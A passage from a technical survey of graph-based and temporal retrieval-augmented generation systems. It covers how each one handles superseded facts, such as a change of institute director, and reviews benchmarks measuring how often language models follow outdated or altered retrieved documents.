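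Until late 2024, users of Microsoft's library had to re-index the whole collection whenever it changed. Microsoft's *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0* introduced an update command that adds new content to the existing index. According to the 2026 documentation on Mintlify, the command merges new entities with existing ones, updates the relations, recomputes the communities, and creates or updates their reports. It saves the result in a separate folder so that the operator can go back to the old index.

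The command doesn't determine which director is current. The edges B – institute and C – institute join different pairs of nodes, so adding one doesn't replace the other. The original plan on GitHub, *Incremental indexing (adding new content)*, covered only adding content and left out removal, manual editing and the tagging needed for questions about recent changes. The 2026 list of steps doesn't include removal either, so an operator who withdraws B's old staff page would probably have to rebuild the index to remove what the model extracted from it.

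The developers also considered saving money by recomputing a community only after it had changed enough. This is risky for current facts, because the appointment of a director may add only a few edges to a community of hundreds. The change could fall below the threshold, leaving in place a report that still names B.

### LightRAG: no communities

Guo and colleagues designed LightRAG to avoid this cost. It extracts entities and relations in much the same way but doesn't divide the graph into communities. Each entity and relation has one or more search keys and a paragraph that summarises what the documents contain about it. An entity's key is its name, while a relation can have several keys, including broad themes such as "leadership" or "research policy".

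LightRAG uses a model to pick out narrow and broad keywords from the question. It matches the narrow ones to entities and the broad ones to relations, then adds the nodes one link away. For "Who directs the institute?" it would probably find the institute's node, with B and C as its neighbours. In tests with invented overview questions on four sets of textbooks, a model acting as judge chose LightRAG over plain retrieval in 60 to 85 per cent of comparisons, depending on the subject. It chose LightRAG over Microsoft GraphRAG in 50 to 55 per cent.

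An update is simple. If V and E are the existing nodes and edges, and V′ and E′ are those from the new document, the new graph is

(V ∪ V′, E ∪ E′)

The union adds C without rebuilding anything and leaves B's edge unchanged. Guo and colleagues present this as an advantage because historical data remains available, but they also list awareness of time among the features LightRAG still lacks.

The software can now delete documents, according to the project's page, HKUDS's *LightRAG*. It then rebuilds the affected descriptions from stored model output. An operator could therefore remove B's press release, but the archive would lose the record of B's appointment.

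By default, LightRAG limits the number of chunks associated with each entity or relation. Once an entity exceeds the limit, the system stops updating its description, because the developers consider it rich enough by then. The institute appears in nearly every document in its archive, so its node would be among the first to reach the limit. If that happened in 2024, the description would still name B after C's appointment.

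### HippoRAG 2: ranking the original passages

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues blame model-written summaries for much of the poor performance of earlier graph systems on factual questions. Their system, HippoRAG 2, uses the graph only to decide which original passages to retrieve. A model extracts triples from each passage, such as (C, directs, institute). HippoRAG 2 links names with similar embeddings, so that two spellings of the institute's name connect. It also adds a node for each passage and links it to the entities in that passage.

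For each question, the system finds the five triples closest to it, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The entities in the remaining triples become starting points for personalised PageRank, a variant of the method Google first used to rank web pages. Imagine someone who walks from node to node along random links and, at each step, has a fixed chance α of jumping back to one of the starting points. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

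r = α · s + (1 − α) · M · r

Here r is the list of scores, s gives the probability of each starting point, and M divides each node's score equally among its neighbours. Nodes close to several starting points score highest. A passage can score well without resembling the question if a short chain of links leads to it.

For the question "Where did the institute's director study?", the retrieved triples are (B, directs, institute) and (C, directs, institute), so the walk starts from B, C and the institute with equal probability, and α is 0.5. The graph also links C to a university and each passage to the entities it mentions.

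| Passage | Entities it mentions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 press release | Institute, B | 0.093 |
| 2025 press release | Institute, C | 0.067 |
| C's CV | C, the university | 0.040 |
| Canteen opening hours | None of these | 0 |

The CV gets a score although it doesn't mention the institute, so it would be hard to find with plain retrieval. But B's press release ranks first because B has only two links, so half of the score leaving B's node goes to the press release, whereas C's score is divided among four neighbours. The calculation doesn't use dates. (The real system also gives every passage a small starting probability based on its similarity to the question, so the canteen page would score slightly above 0.) This is better than a merged summary because the model receives the press releases themselves. If all three passages fit in its context and the releases are dated, it can work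 out that C is the current director and take the university from the CV.

The researchers compared the systems on seven sets of questions, using Llama 3.3 70B to write the answers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. MuSiQue and 2Wiki consist of multi-hop questions.

| Method | Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | Average of all seven |
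|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 54.9 | 26.1 | 42.8 | 38.4 |
| Best plain retrieval | 61.9 | 45.7 | 61.5 | 57.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 46.9 | 38.5 | 58.6 | 49.6 |
| LightRAG | 16.6 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 6.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.3 | 48.6 | 71.0 | 59.8 |

HippoRAG 2's largest gain over plain retrieval was on 2Wiki, and it was barely ahead on Natural Questions. LightRAG's scores are implausibly low, well below those of a model given no documents. Part of the reason may be that F1 penalises long answers, so a correct name inside a long paragraph gets a very low score. The document collections were fixed, so these results also don't show what happens when a newer document contradicts an older one.

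### LazyGraphRAG: no summaries in advance

Microsoft's LazyGraphRAG removes the language model from indexing altogether. Ordinary language-processing software picks out noun phrases and records which ones occur together, and the program divides the graph into communities without writing reports on them. Indexing costs the same as for plain retrieval, which is 0.1 per cent of the cost for full Microsoft GraphRAG.

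The system first uses the language model when a question arrives, to split it into three to five smaller questions. For each of these, the system ranks the chunks by similarity and the communities by their best chunks. The model then checks chunks for relevance, community by community, until it stops finding relevant ones or reaches a fixed limit on checks. It extracts claims from the relevant chunks and uses them to write the answer.

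Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* compared four versions of LazyGraphRAG with other systems on 200 invented questions about 1,397 health news articles. The three versions that wrote their answers with the same model as the competing systems won all 96 comparisons, all but one by a statistically significant margin. The judge, again a language model, rated answers on comprehensiveness, diversity, relevance and how well they helped the reader understand the subject. In a second test, against plain retrieval with a million-token context window, LazyGraphRAG's answers to narrow questions drawn from the articles were not significantly more relevant.

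Microsoft recommends the method for data that arrives continuously. It helps with current facts because it stores no reports that could still name B. The model reads the original chunks when someone asks a question, so it can use C's press release as soon as the release is indexed. But the method ranks chunks by similarity, as plain retrieval does, and B's release is as similar to the question as C's.

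### What one node per entity could do

The most promising feature of a graph for keeping answers up to date is that it links everything about an entity to one node. A plain index doesn't connect the two press releases, but a graph attaches both claims to the institute's node. A program adding C's release could find the claim about B there, apply the rule that an institute normally has one director, and mark the older claim as superseded. This check would be made once and would help with every later question. With plain retrieval, the model has to sort out the two releases each time, and it can do so only if it receives both.

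None of the four designs includes such a check. Microsoft GraphRAG comes closest, because a model reads all the descriptions of the institute together when it merges them, but undated descriptions don't show which director came later.

The check would also depend on careful extraction. In the 2024 version of Microsoft GraphRAG, "the Institute" and the institute's full name would become two nodes, so the claims about B and C might never be compared. The program would have to treat "directs", "heads" and "was appointed to lead" as the same relation. It would also have to distinguish relations that allow only one holder at a time, since a new board member doesn't replace the others.

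Even then, the order in which documents arrive doesn't reliably show which claim is newer. If someone scans a 2018 annual report into the archive in 2026, a program that always uses the most recently added document will list A as the director again. To avoid this, the graph has to record when each fact was true, as temporal graphs do.

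## The view that every fact needs dates: temporal graphs

A company's archive will contain different revenue figures for 2021 and 2022. Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* that existing retrieval systems can't tell these two facts apart. The sentences stating them differ only in the year and the amount, so their embeddings are almost the same. An ordinary knowledge graph stores each fact as (company, revenue, amount), without the year. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *IA-RAG* that the phrases "policies before 2008" and "policies after 2008" also have nearly identical embeddings.

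A document's date can differ from the dates of the facts in it, as *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out, so labelling each chunk with its document's date and filtering by that date can still return out-of-date facts. The institute's 2023 annual report could include a history page about A's years as director, and a filter for 2023 would let that page through.

Supporters of temporal graphs therefore attach dates to the facts themselves. In the fullest version, each edge has a validity interval with a start date and, once a later fact supersedes it, an end date. The graph would record that A directed the institute from 2015 to 2021, B from 2021 to 2025, and C from 2025 with no end date. A program could then find the director for 2018 or 2026 by checking which interval contains that date, without comparing any wording.

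### TG-RAG: a timestamp on every edge

Han and colleagues published their system, TG-RAG, in October 2025. It gives each fact a single timestamp instead of an interval. A language model reads each 1,200-token chunk, picks out the dates, the entities and the relations, and writes them as quadruples:

(v₁, v₂, e, τ)

Here v₁ and v₂ are entities, e is the relation between them, and τ is the timestamp. When the same two entities have a relation at several times, TG-RAG keeps a separate edge for each time. In the institute's archive, it would extract (B, institute, directs, 2021) from B's press release, (B, institute, leads, 2023) from the annual report, and (C, institute, directs, 2025) from C's press release. Microsoft GraphRAG would merge the two edges for B into one, with a single description.

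A second layer of the graph holds the dates, with years divided into quarters, months and days. Each date links to the edges that belong to it. The model writes a report on every date, starting with the shortest periods and using those reports to write the ones on longer periods. The report on 2023 would name B as director, and it would still be correct after C's appointment.

When someone asks a question, a model first works out the set of dates T that the answer requires. The system finds the 20 edges whose embeddings best match the question. It then takes the entities on those edges that fall within T as starting points for personalised PageRank, the random-walk method that HippoRAG 2 also uses. This gives each entity v a score s(v), from which the system calculates a score for each edge ε and each chunk c:

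s(ε) = 1[τ ∈ T] · ( s(v₁) + s(v₂) )

s(c) = Π (1 + γ) · Σ s(ε), over the edges extracted from c

The term 1[τ ∈ T] is 1 if the edge's timestamp lies in the required period and 0 otherwise, and γ is the cosine similarity between an edge and the question. An edge from the wrong period therefore adds nothing, however similar it is to the question. The published formula sums s(ε) over all the edges found for the question, which would give every chunk the same total and stop the date filter from affecting the ranking. Han and colleagues probably meant the version above.

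Suppose someone asks, "Who became the institute's director in 2025?" T contains only 2025, so the walk starts from C and the institute with equal probability. With a 0.5 chance of jumping back at each step, the scores are 0.50 for the institute, 0.33 for C and 0.17 for B. In the last column of the table, the system ignores dates, the walk starts from all three entities with equal probability, and every edge counts. The similarities are invented.

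| Chunk | Similarity γ | Chunk score with the date filter | Chunk score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 press release (B) | 0.96 | 0 | 1.49 |
| 2023 annual report (B) | 0.92 | 0 | 1.46 |
| 2025 press release (C) | 0.95 | 1.63 | 1.34 |

Without the filter, C's release ranks last because B has two edges to the institute and so gets a higher PageRank score. With the filter, C's release is the only chunk that gets a score.

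The same rule causes trouble with a question about 2026 if the archive has no document on the directorship from that year. No edge then has a 2026 timestamp, so every chunk scores 0, although C is still the director. An appointment lasts for years, but a single timestamp records only one point in them. The model that chooses T would have to include 2025 as well. A question such as "Who directs the institute?" has no date to filter by. In their tests on ordinary questions, Han and colleagues switched the filter off whenever a question had no clear period, which gives the result in the last column of the table.

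### The earnings-call test

Han and colleagues built a test set, ECT-QA, from transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly meetings where a company's managers discuss results with investors. The 480 transcripts cover 24 companies from 2020 to 2024 and total about 1.58 million tokens. GPT-4o mini wrote 1,005 questions on specific facts, mostly from groups of three to eight related sentences, and people reviewed them. A typical question asks in which quarter of a given period a company's margin was highest. The transcripts contain no answer to 261 of the questions.

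The researchers first indexed the 384 transcripts from 2020 to 2023 and asked the 656 questions that required no later transcripts. They then added the 96 transcripts from 2024, repeated those questions, and asked 349 new ones that required the added transcripts. GPT-4o mini answered the questions and also judged each part of an answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The table gives the share judged correct.

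| Method | Old questions, before the update | Old questions, after it | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.390 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 0.405 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| LightRAG | 0.406 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.410 | 0.399 | 0.372 |
| TG-RAG | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.617 |
| Correct passages supplied | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.874 |

The graphs without dates were barely better than plain retrieval, and on the new questions two of them were slightly worse. TG-RAG led by about 0.2 throughout, and its score dropped little when the new documents were added. It also had the lowest share of incorrect answers on the old questions. On the new ones, HippoRAG 2 had a lower share (0.136 against 0.167), but it refused to answer almost half of them.

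Without the date filter, TG-RAG's score on the old questions fell from 0.599 to 0.382. Switching off PageRank as well raised it to 0.482, so following links through the graph does harm when they can lead to the wrong years. Removing the timestamps from the graph too lowered the score to 0.381. The timestamps alone therefore added about 0.10, and the filter and PageRank together added another 0.12.

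Earnings calls suit this design unusually well because each transcript belongs to one quarter and companies restate the same figures every quarter, so one timestamp per fact is enough. Han and colleagues count a question as time-sensitive only if it contains an expression such as "in 2023" that affects the answer. Their test therefore leaves out questions like "Who directs the institute?", the kind that most often gets a stale answer. On Natural Questions, where few questions name a period, TG-RAG's F1 score was 64.8, compared with 63.3 for HippoRAG 2.

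### What an update costs

Han and colleagues also counted the tokens that each system's language model read (prompt) and wrote (completion) while building the index and while adding the 2024 transcripts. The figures are in millions.

| System | First index: prompt + completion | Update: prompt + completion | Update as a share of the first index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 37.1 + 17.7 | 30.0 + 7.8 | 69% |
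| LightRAG | 17.1 + 9.0 | 4.6 + 2.6 | 28% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 3.2 + 1.1 | 0.8 + 0.3 | 26% |
| TG-RAG | 6.3 + 7.1 | 1.6 + 2.0 | 27% |

The update increased the number of documents by a quarter, and three of the systems used roughly a quarter as many tokens for it as they had for the first index. Microsoft GraphRAG used far more because it regenerated its community reports. TG-RAG used about a tenth as many tokens as GraphRAG for the update. The percentage saved in money would be smaller, because providers usually charge several times more for completion tokens than for prompt tokens, and TG-RAG generated about a quarter as many completion tokens as GraphRAG.

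TG-RAG saves tokens because a new document affects only the reports on its own dates and on the longer periods that contain them. If C took office on 1 September 2025, the system would write or revise only the reports on that day, that month, the third quarter and the year. Dating the facts also handles old documents that arrive late. If a 2018 document is scanned in 2026, its facts go under 2018 and don't affect C's edge, provided that the model extracts the right year.

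Updating HippoRAG 2 took even less compute, because it writes no reports. An operator who only wants updates that take little compute therefore doesn't need a hierarchy of dates. TG-RAG's reports are useful mainly for broad questions about a period. On 72 such questions, a model acting as judge rated TG-RAG's answers better than GraphRAG's 83 per cent of the time.

### Dates inside nodes and between events

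*T-GRAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) keeps one node per entity but stores the node's descriptions separately for each date. In the paper's example, an ordinary graph's node for the carmaker Audi might hold the phrase "1.8 million units delivered" with no sign of which year it describes. T-GRAG first has a model split a question about several dates into one question per date. For each of these, it searches only the part of the graph from that date, selecting the 30 nodes closest to the question and then the 15 best descriptions within them. A question about the institute's directors in 2018, 2023 and 2025 would become three searches, and the model would combine the three answers.

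Li and colleagues tested the system on 2,292 questions drawn from Audi's annual reports for 2012 to 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen 2.5 72B. GraphRAG here is a small reimplementation of Microsoft's system.

| Dates in the question | Number of questions | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG | T-GRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,538 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 78.2 |
| Two | 524 | 51.0 | 37.9 | 63.7 |
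| Three or more | 113 | 46.0 | 33.6 | 69.9 |
| None | 117 | 68.4 | 80.3 | 81.2 |

T-GRAG's lead was largest on questions with three or more dates, where splitting the question accounted for about 25 points, averaged over three models. On undated questions, it beat GraphRAG by one question. T-GRAG searches all periods when a question has no date, so "Who directs the institute?" would bring back both B and C. The test couldn't show this problem because the researchers checked the undated questions by hand to avoid conflicts over time, such as changes of Audi's chief executive. T-GRAG also dates each fact by the period of its source document, so it would assign the 2023 report's history page about A to 2023.

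*Right Answer at the Right Time* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR-RAG, which starts from databases of dated events and so does not need to extract them from text. It groups events into categories, such as "person resigns from organisation" and "person joins organisation", and links two categories when they share most of their parts and their events tend to occur close together in time. For each question, it finds the 10 most similar events, runs personalised PageRank from their categories, and searches the 20 highest-ranked categories for the final 10 events. If the question is who took over after B resigned, the search can move from the resignation to the appointments that usually follow one.

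On samples of 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, STAR-RAG's first answer was correct 76.9, 39.8 and 30.5 per cent of the time. The best competitor on each dataset scored 69.5, 32.1 and 25.5 per cent. On questions that involve several events, STAR-RAG scored 44.4 per cent, against 23.8 for T-GRAG. It gave the model about 600 tokens per question, 97 per cent fewer than one of the graph systems without dates, but took about 10 seconds longer than that system to answer. STAR-RAG favours events that are close in time but doesn't exclude events outside the question's period, so it is better suited to questions like "what happened next?" than "who holds the post now?"

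### Graphiti: two records of time

Graphiti comes closest to storing full validity intervals. It is the open-source program that the company Zep runs inside its commercial memory service for AI agents. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Zep*. They all work for the company, so the test results are the company's own evaluation of its product.

Each edge has up to four dates. Two record when the fact became true and stopped being true, and two record when the system learned it and stopped accepting it. Suppose the institute issues a press release on 10 June 2025 stating that C will succeed B on 1 September, and the operator loads it two days later.

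| Edge | True from | True until | System learned it | System retracted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B directs the institute | 1 March 2021 | 1 September 2025 | 3 March 2021 | 12 June 2025 |
| C directs the institute | 1 September 2025 | (blank) | 12 June 2025 | (blank) |

B's edge had no end date until June 2025. When C's edge arrives, a language model compares it with similar existing edges and looks for contradictions. If it finds one that overlaps in time, the program sets the old edge's end to the new edge's start. It keeps the old edge, so the graph can still answer a question about 2023. The first pair of dates shows that B was the director in July 2025. An operator can use the second pair to explain a past answer, such as why the system, asked in May who would be in charge that autumn, would have named B.

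Graphiti searches by embeddings, by keywords and by following edges, then passes the facts to the model with their date ranges. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for not using time during retrieval. If that is right, the dates help only when the search returns the current fact.

Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, and compared it with giving the model the whole history, about 115,000 tokens. With GPT-4o, Zep raised accuracy from 60.2 to 71.2 per cent and cut the median response time from 29 seconds to under 3. The 78 questions on facts that changed during the conversations are the most relevant to stale answers. On these, Zep raised GPT-4o's score from 78.2 to 83.3 per cent but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 76.9 to 74.4. The scores changed by only four questions for GPT-4o and two for GPT-4o mini, so they are weak evidence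 on whether closing old intervals helps.

Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, tested his own system on the same benchmark, keeping the graph, questions and judges fixed and changing only whether the prompt included each fact's dates. Including them raised accuracy, averaged over four answering models, from 66.3 to 82.7 per cent on changed facts and from 49.6 to 88.1 per cent on questions about order and duration. Storing dates is therefore of limited use unless the model also receives them. The same change brought almost no gain on ECT-QA, where the text of every transcript already includes its quarter.

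### Where the dates come from

A graph can store only the dates that a program finds, and Rajah notes that most prose contains none. His system records a period only if the text gives one, and discards vague expressions such as "later" because he considers a wrong date worse than a missing one. It treats an undated fact as always valid. B's edge has no end date, so it would stay valid indefinitely unless something closed it.

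Rajah's main method for closing an edge needs no model and no dates. The operator lists relations that can't both hold, such as "generates cash" and "consumes cash", and when two facts conflict, the method closes the edge from the earlier document. This works only when both facts concern the same two entities in the same order, as when a company's programme goes from earning money to losing it. It would miss C's appointment, because "B directs the institute" and "C directs the institute" have different subjects. Rajah offers a model-based check for such cases, like Graphiti's, but it didn't improve his benchmark scores.

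Graphiti's approach can detect the change of director, but a successor's first day isn't always the predecessor's last. If B left in May 2025 and C started in September, the graph would show B in charge all summer. If B left and the institute appointed nobody, no new fact would contradict B's edge, so the edge would stay open.

Start dates can go wrong too. Under Graphiti's prompt, a present-tense fact starts on the date of the message that contains it. This makes sense for chat, where a message like "I work at the institute" usually has a reliable date. With the 2023 annual report, B's term would appear to start in 2023. If someone scans the 2018 report in 2026 and the program uses the scanning date, the graph will list A as director from 2026. Graphiti prioritizes the information it received last, so it could then close C's interval.

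IA-RAG, a system by Wang and colleagues, marks uncertain dates instead of leaving them out. It stores each fact with a start, an end and a flag for uncertain ends, and labels pairs of related facts with one of 13 relations between their intervals, such as "before", "overlaps" or "meets" (one ends as the other begins). A model then uses neighbouring facts to narrow the uncertain dates, so C's start in 2025 could supply the end of B's term. This step added only 0.6 to 2.4 points of accuracy on three benchmarks, and the researchers list date-extraction errors among the system's limitations.

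Laws and contracts are harder still. An amendment to the institute's statutes might change the length of a director's term and leave every other clause in force, so the new version would replace only part of the old one. *TimelyRAG* (2026) distinguishes such overlapping versions from separate editions, where the system only has to choose the right one, and notes that earlier methods mainly handle separate editions. To represent overlapping versions, a graph would need a date interval for every clause.

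### Results on other teams' data

The developers of each system ran most of these tests themselves, and the teams of Han and Li also built the question sets. Wang and colleagues reran several of the systems on three older benchmarks, using a fairly small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to build the graphs and answer the questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | TimeQA | TempReason | ComplexTR |
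|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 56.3 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 40.3 | 56.1 | 43.2 |
| T-GRAG | 29.9 | 55.4 | 27.7 |
| TG-RAG | 47.8 | 30.9 | 50.2 |
| DyG-RAG | 58.8 | 84.8 | 55.6 |
| IA-RAG | 61.7 | 80.2 | 66.0 |

TG-RAG and T-GRAG both scored below plain retrieval on all three question sets. The exact scores deserve caution, because Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival system and a small model may extract dates badly. But the result is consistent with the weakness in TG-RAG's scoring rule. Many of these questions ask which position or team someone had at a given date, and the person often started there years earlier, as C would have for a question about the directorship in 2026. TG-RAG gives such an edge a score of zero. DyG-RAG, another system that builds a graph of dated events, beat plain retrieval on every set, so dates can help with these questions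 if the system is designed suitably.

Zhu and colleagues, who developed STAR-RAG, also reran T-GRAG on their three datasets. T-GRAG trailed the best graph method without dates by 2.2 points on one dataset and led by 0.8 and 2.6 points on the others. Both leads were much smaller than its lead on the Audi reports.

Details unrelated to time can matter more than the graph. Rajah found that his program was dropping retrieved passages that didn't fit its prompt-length limit. Fixing this raised his system's score on a sample of 78 ECT-QA questions from 0.385 to 0.718 with the same graph. That gain of 0.333 is larger than TG-RAG's 0.194 lead over Microsoft GraphRAG on the 656 old questions before the update. Rajah later reported 0.807 on transcripts from six of the companies, but he used Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model than Han and colleagues used, so the difference from TG-RAG's 0.599 can't be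 credited to his graph alone.

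## Does retrieval help when old documents are still in the index?

Guu et al. and Lewis et al. replaced their models' old copy of Wikipedia with a newer one. The institute's archive, by contrast, keeps B's press release alongside C's. Suppose a model with a June 2026 cutoff would correctly name C without retrieval, but a search returns only B's release. Researchers call this disagreement between a model's weights and its context a knowledge conflict. If the model follows the document, retrieval makes its answer out of date.

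### Following a document against better knowledge

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often this happens. It used 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. It then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts, for example multiplying a dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. Each model answered first without the document and then with it.

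| Model | Follows a wrong document over its own correct answer | Keeps its own correct answer | Follows a correct document over its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |

All six models made good use of correct documents, but they differed widely in how often they rejected wrong ones. The further a document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For example, one question asked for a maximum daily dose, which was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It repeated a document that gave 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. Models also adopted the document's value more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

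By that measure, a superseded document is a hard case because its content was once true and so looks plausible, and nothing about B's name would make a model suspicious. Wu and colleagues used one document per question in their main test. Adding four more documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus follow the wrong one less often but also lowered their overall accuracy.

Newer models still have the problem. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,250 questions with a sound passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.9 per cent correctly with the sound passages and 63.0 per cent with the altered ones. Three Claude models from 2025 and 2026 scored 76 to 79 per cent on the altered passages, but Gemini had written the alterations, which may have made them harder for Gemini to resist. In a harsher test with 500 questions, the only document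 asserted a common misconception, and accuracy was 15 per cent. The researchers did not ask those questions without a document, so it is unknown how much the document lowered accuracy.

Telling the model to override a document that contradicts established facts raised Gemini's accuracy from 58 to 79 per cent where the alteration had swapped a name. Where it had changed a date, accuracy rose only from 69 to 70 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues also tried a five-step prompt in which the model writes down the document's answer and its own, compares them, isolates the disputed claim and decides. Accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent on the altered passages but fell from 84.9 to 67.2 per cent on the sound ones.

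When a fact has changed, the model's own knowledge may be out of date. A model with a 2024 cutoff that has learned to discount documents that contradict it may therefore reject C's press release. The instruction helps only if the model's knowledge is newer than the document.

### One outdated document

*Stale-Document Poisoning* uses statements that official sources made and later withdrew, whereas Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues invented their errors. It has 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* decision in 2024, after it had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades. Each reversal comes with a question, the old and current answers, and a dated source for both.

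The researchers first asked 12 models medical questions without any documents. On 33 long-settled reversals, the models scored between 88 and 100 per cent. On 87 recent reversals, they scored between 61 per cent (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 90 per cent (DeepSeek-V3), with GPT-4o at 76 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 87. The two sets contain different questions, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

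The main test looks only at questions that a model answers correctly without a document. The poisoning rate is the share of these that it gets wrong once it sees the outdated one:

P = (right without a document, wrong with the old one) / (right without a document)

The document is a single line that gives a year and a recommended approach. The researchers varied its label and whether the prompt told the model to follow it, using an instruction that ended "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". The table gives poisoning rates on medical questions for two small models.

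| What the prompt contained | Qwen 2.5 7B (51 questions) | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Old document with its year | 37% | 30% |
| Old document labelled "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| Old document with its year, and the instruction | 75% | 66% |
| Old document labelled "most current", and the instruction | 76% | 66% |

Adding the instruction to prefer the document to the plainly labelled version spoiled 19 more answers in each model and improved none. A model that follows this instruction is doing what the operator asked, so the rates of 30 and 37 per cent are a better measure of the old document's own effect. But many retrieval systems tell the model to answer only from the retrieved text, so the higher rates with the instruction also matter in practice.

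The instruction also helps when the document is current. Given the current document and the same instruction, each of six open models gave the current answer on at least 86 of the 87 medical questions and corrected 97 to 100 per cent of the answers it had got wrong without a document. An operator who makes the model follow documents more closely therefore gets more corrections from C's release and more errors from B's.

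The researchers ran the version with the instruction in all four fields. The table gives poisoning rates.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Size gave no consistent protection. In medicine, the larger model of each family gave up more of its correct answers than the smaller one.

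A stronger model, GPT-5.5, answered 92 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly without documents, depending on the field. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89 per cent), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 on platform rules. The paper doesn't explicitly state which prompt GPT-5.5 received. Its standard poisoning test includes an instruction to follow the document, so 89 per cent is probably the rate for a model told to follow it. Nobody has published the figure for GPT-5.5 given the document without that instruction.

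Recognising that a document was old did not prevent the error. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the two small models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, though it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Yet it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had known.

These prompts are much simpler than what a retrieval system produces. A real guideline is many pages long, names its publisher and may mention a revision, and a search usually returns several documents. The model in this test had one line, which it could compare only with its own knowledge.

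### Old and current pages together

Ouyang and colleagues tested the same situation as in the institute's archive, where the old and current versions are both available. They built the questions for HoH by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, sentence by sentence. A program discarded rewordings and spelling corrections, and a small model trained on 2,000 human-checked pairs then picked out the factual changes. For each change, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question that the old and new sentences answer differently. About 3.7 million pairs of altered sentences yielded 96,124 questions. One asks who the current Master of the Horse in the British royal household is. The old answer is Lord de Mauley and the new one is Lord Ashton of Hyde.

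A correct answer scores 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows the average score, multiplied by 100, when the model received three passages. "Off-topic" passages resemble the question but don't contain an answer.

| Model | Current page, two off-topic | Current, old and one off-topic, best match first | The same, newest first | The same, oldest first | Old page, two off-topic |
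|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 67 | 79 | 54 | −67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 48 | 49 | 40 | −65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73 | 35 | 7 | 52 | −61 |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 88 | 63 | 63 | 68 | not tested |

With only two passages, Llama 70B scored 89 when the second was off-topic and 73 when it was the old version. Even six off-topic passages lowered its score by only about a point. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same contrast in a small synthetic test of two Qwen models. Both models did worse when an outdated statement replaced an unrelated one in a prompt of the same size, and every answer that this made wrong gave the old value.

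Having only the old page was worse than having no page. Without any passages, Llama 70B declined most of the questions and scored −19. With the old page and two off-topic ones, it answered wrongly 81 per cent of the time. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the old passages supplied with BoolQ also made most models more likely to give out-of-date answers.

The order of the passages mattered a great deal, even though each passage carried its date. Llama 70B did best with the newest passage first, whereas Qwen 7B scored 7 with the newest first and 52 with the newest last. Both models evidently weighted a passage's position as well as its date, but in opposite ways. Putting the newest result last, as FreshPrompt does, would therefore help Qwen 7B and harm Llama 70B.

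HoH used models from 2024. Its old passages are earlier versions of the same article, nearly identical to the current one. Old pages on the web vary more, which could make them easier to distinguish from current ones, but could also make an outdated answer appear to be supported by several independent sources.

### Ranking newer documents higher

If the model handles old passages badly, the system can try to keep them out. Without date weighting, Ouyang and colleagues' search engine did not favour current versions. It returned a current version in the top five results for 87 per cent of questions and an old version for 88 per cent. Date weighting with the Gaussian decay cut the share for old versions to 50 per cent, but it also cut the share for current versions to 70 per cent.

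In terms of h, the age at which a document loses half its score, the decay for a document a years old is

w(a) = 2^(−(a/h)²)

*Stale-Document Poisoning* tests a re-ranker that adds a date score instead of multiplying by one:

s(d) = 0.5 · cos(q, d) + 0.5 · r(d) + 0.1 · I(d)

Here r(d) is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. I(d) is 1 if the document states that something has been replaced, and 0 otherwise. C's release would get this bonus for the words "C succeeds B as director".

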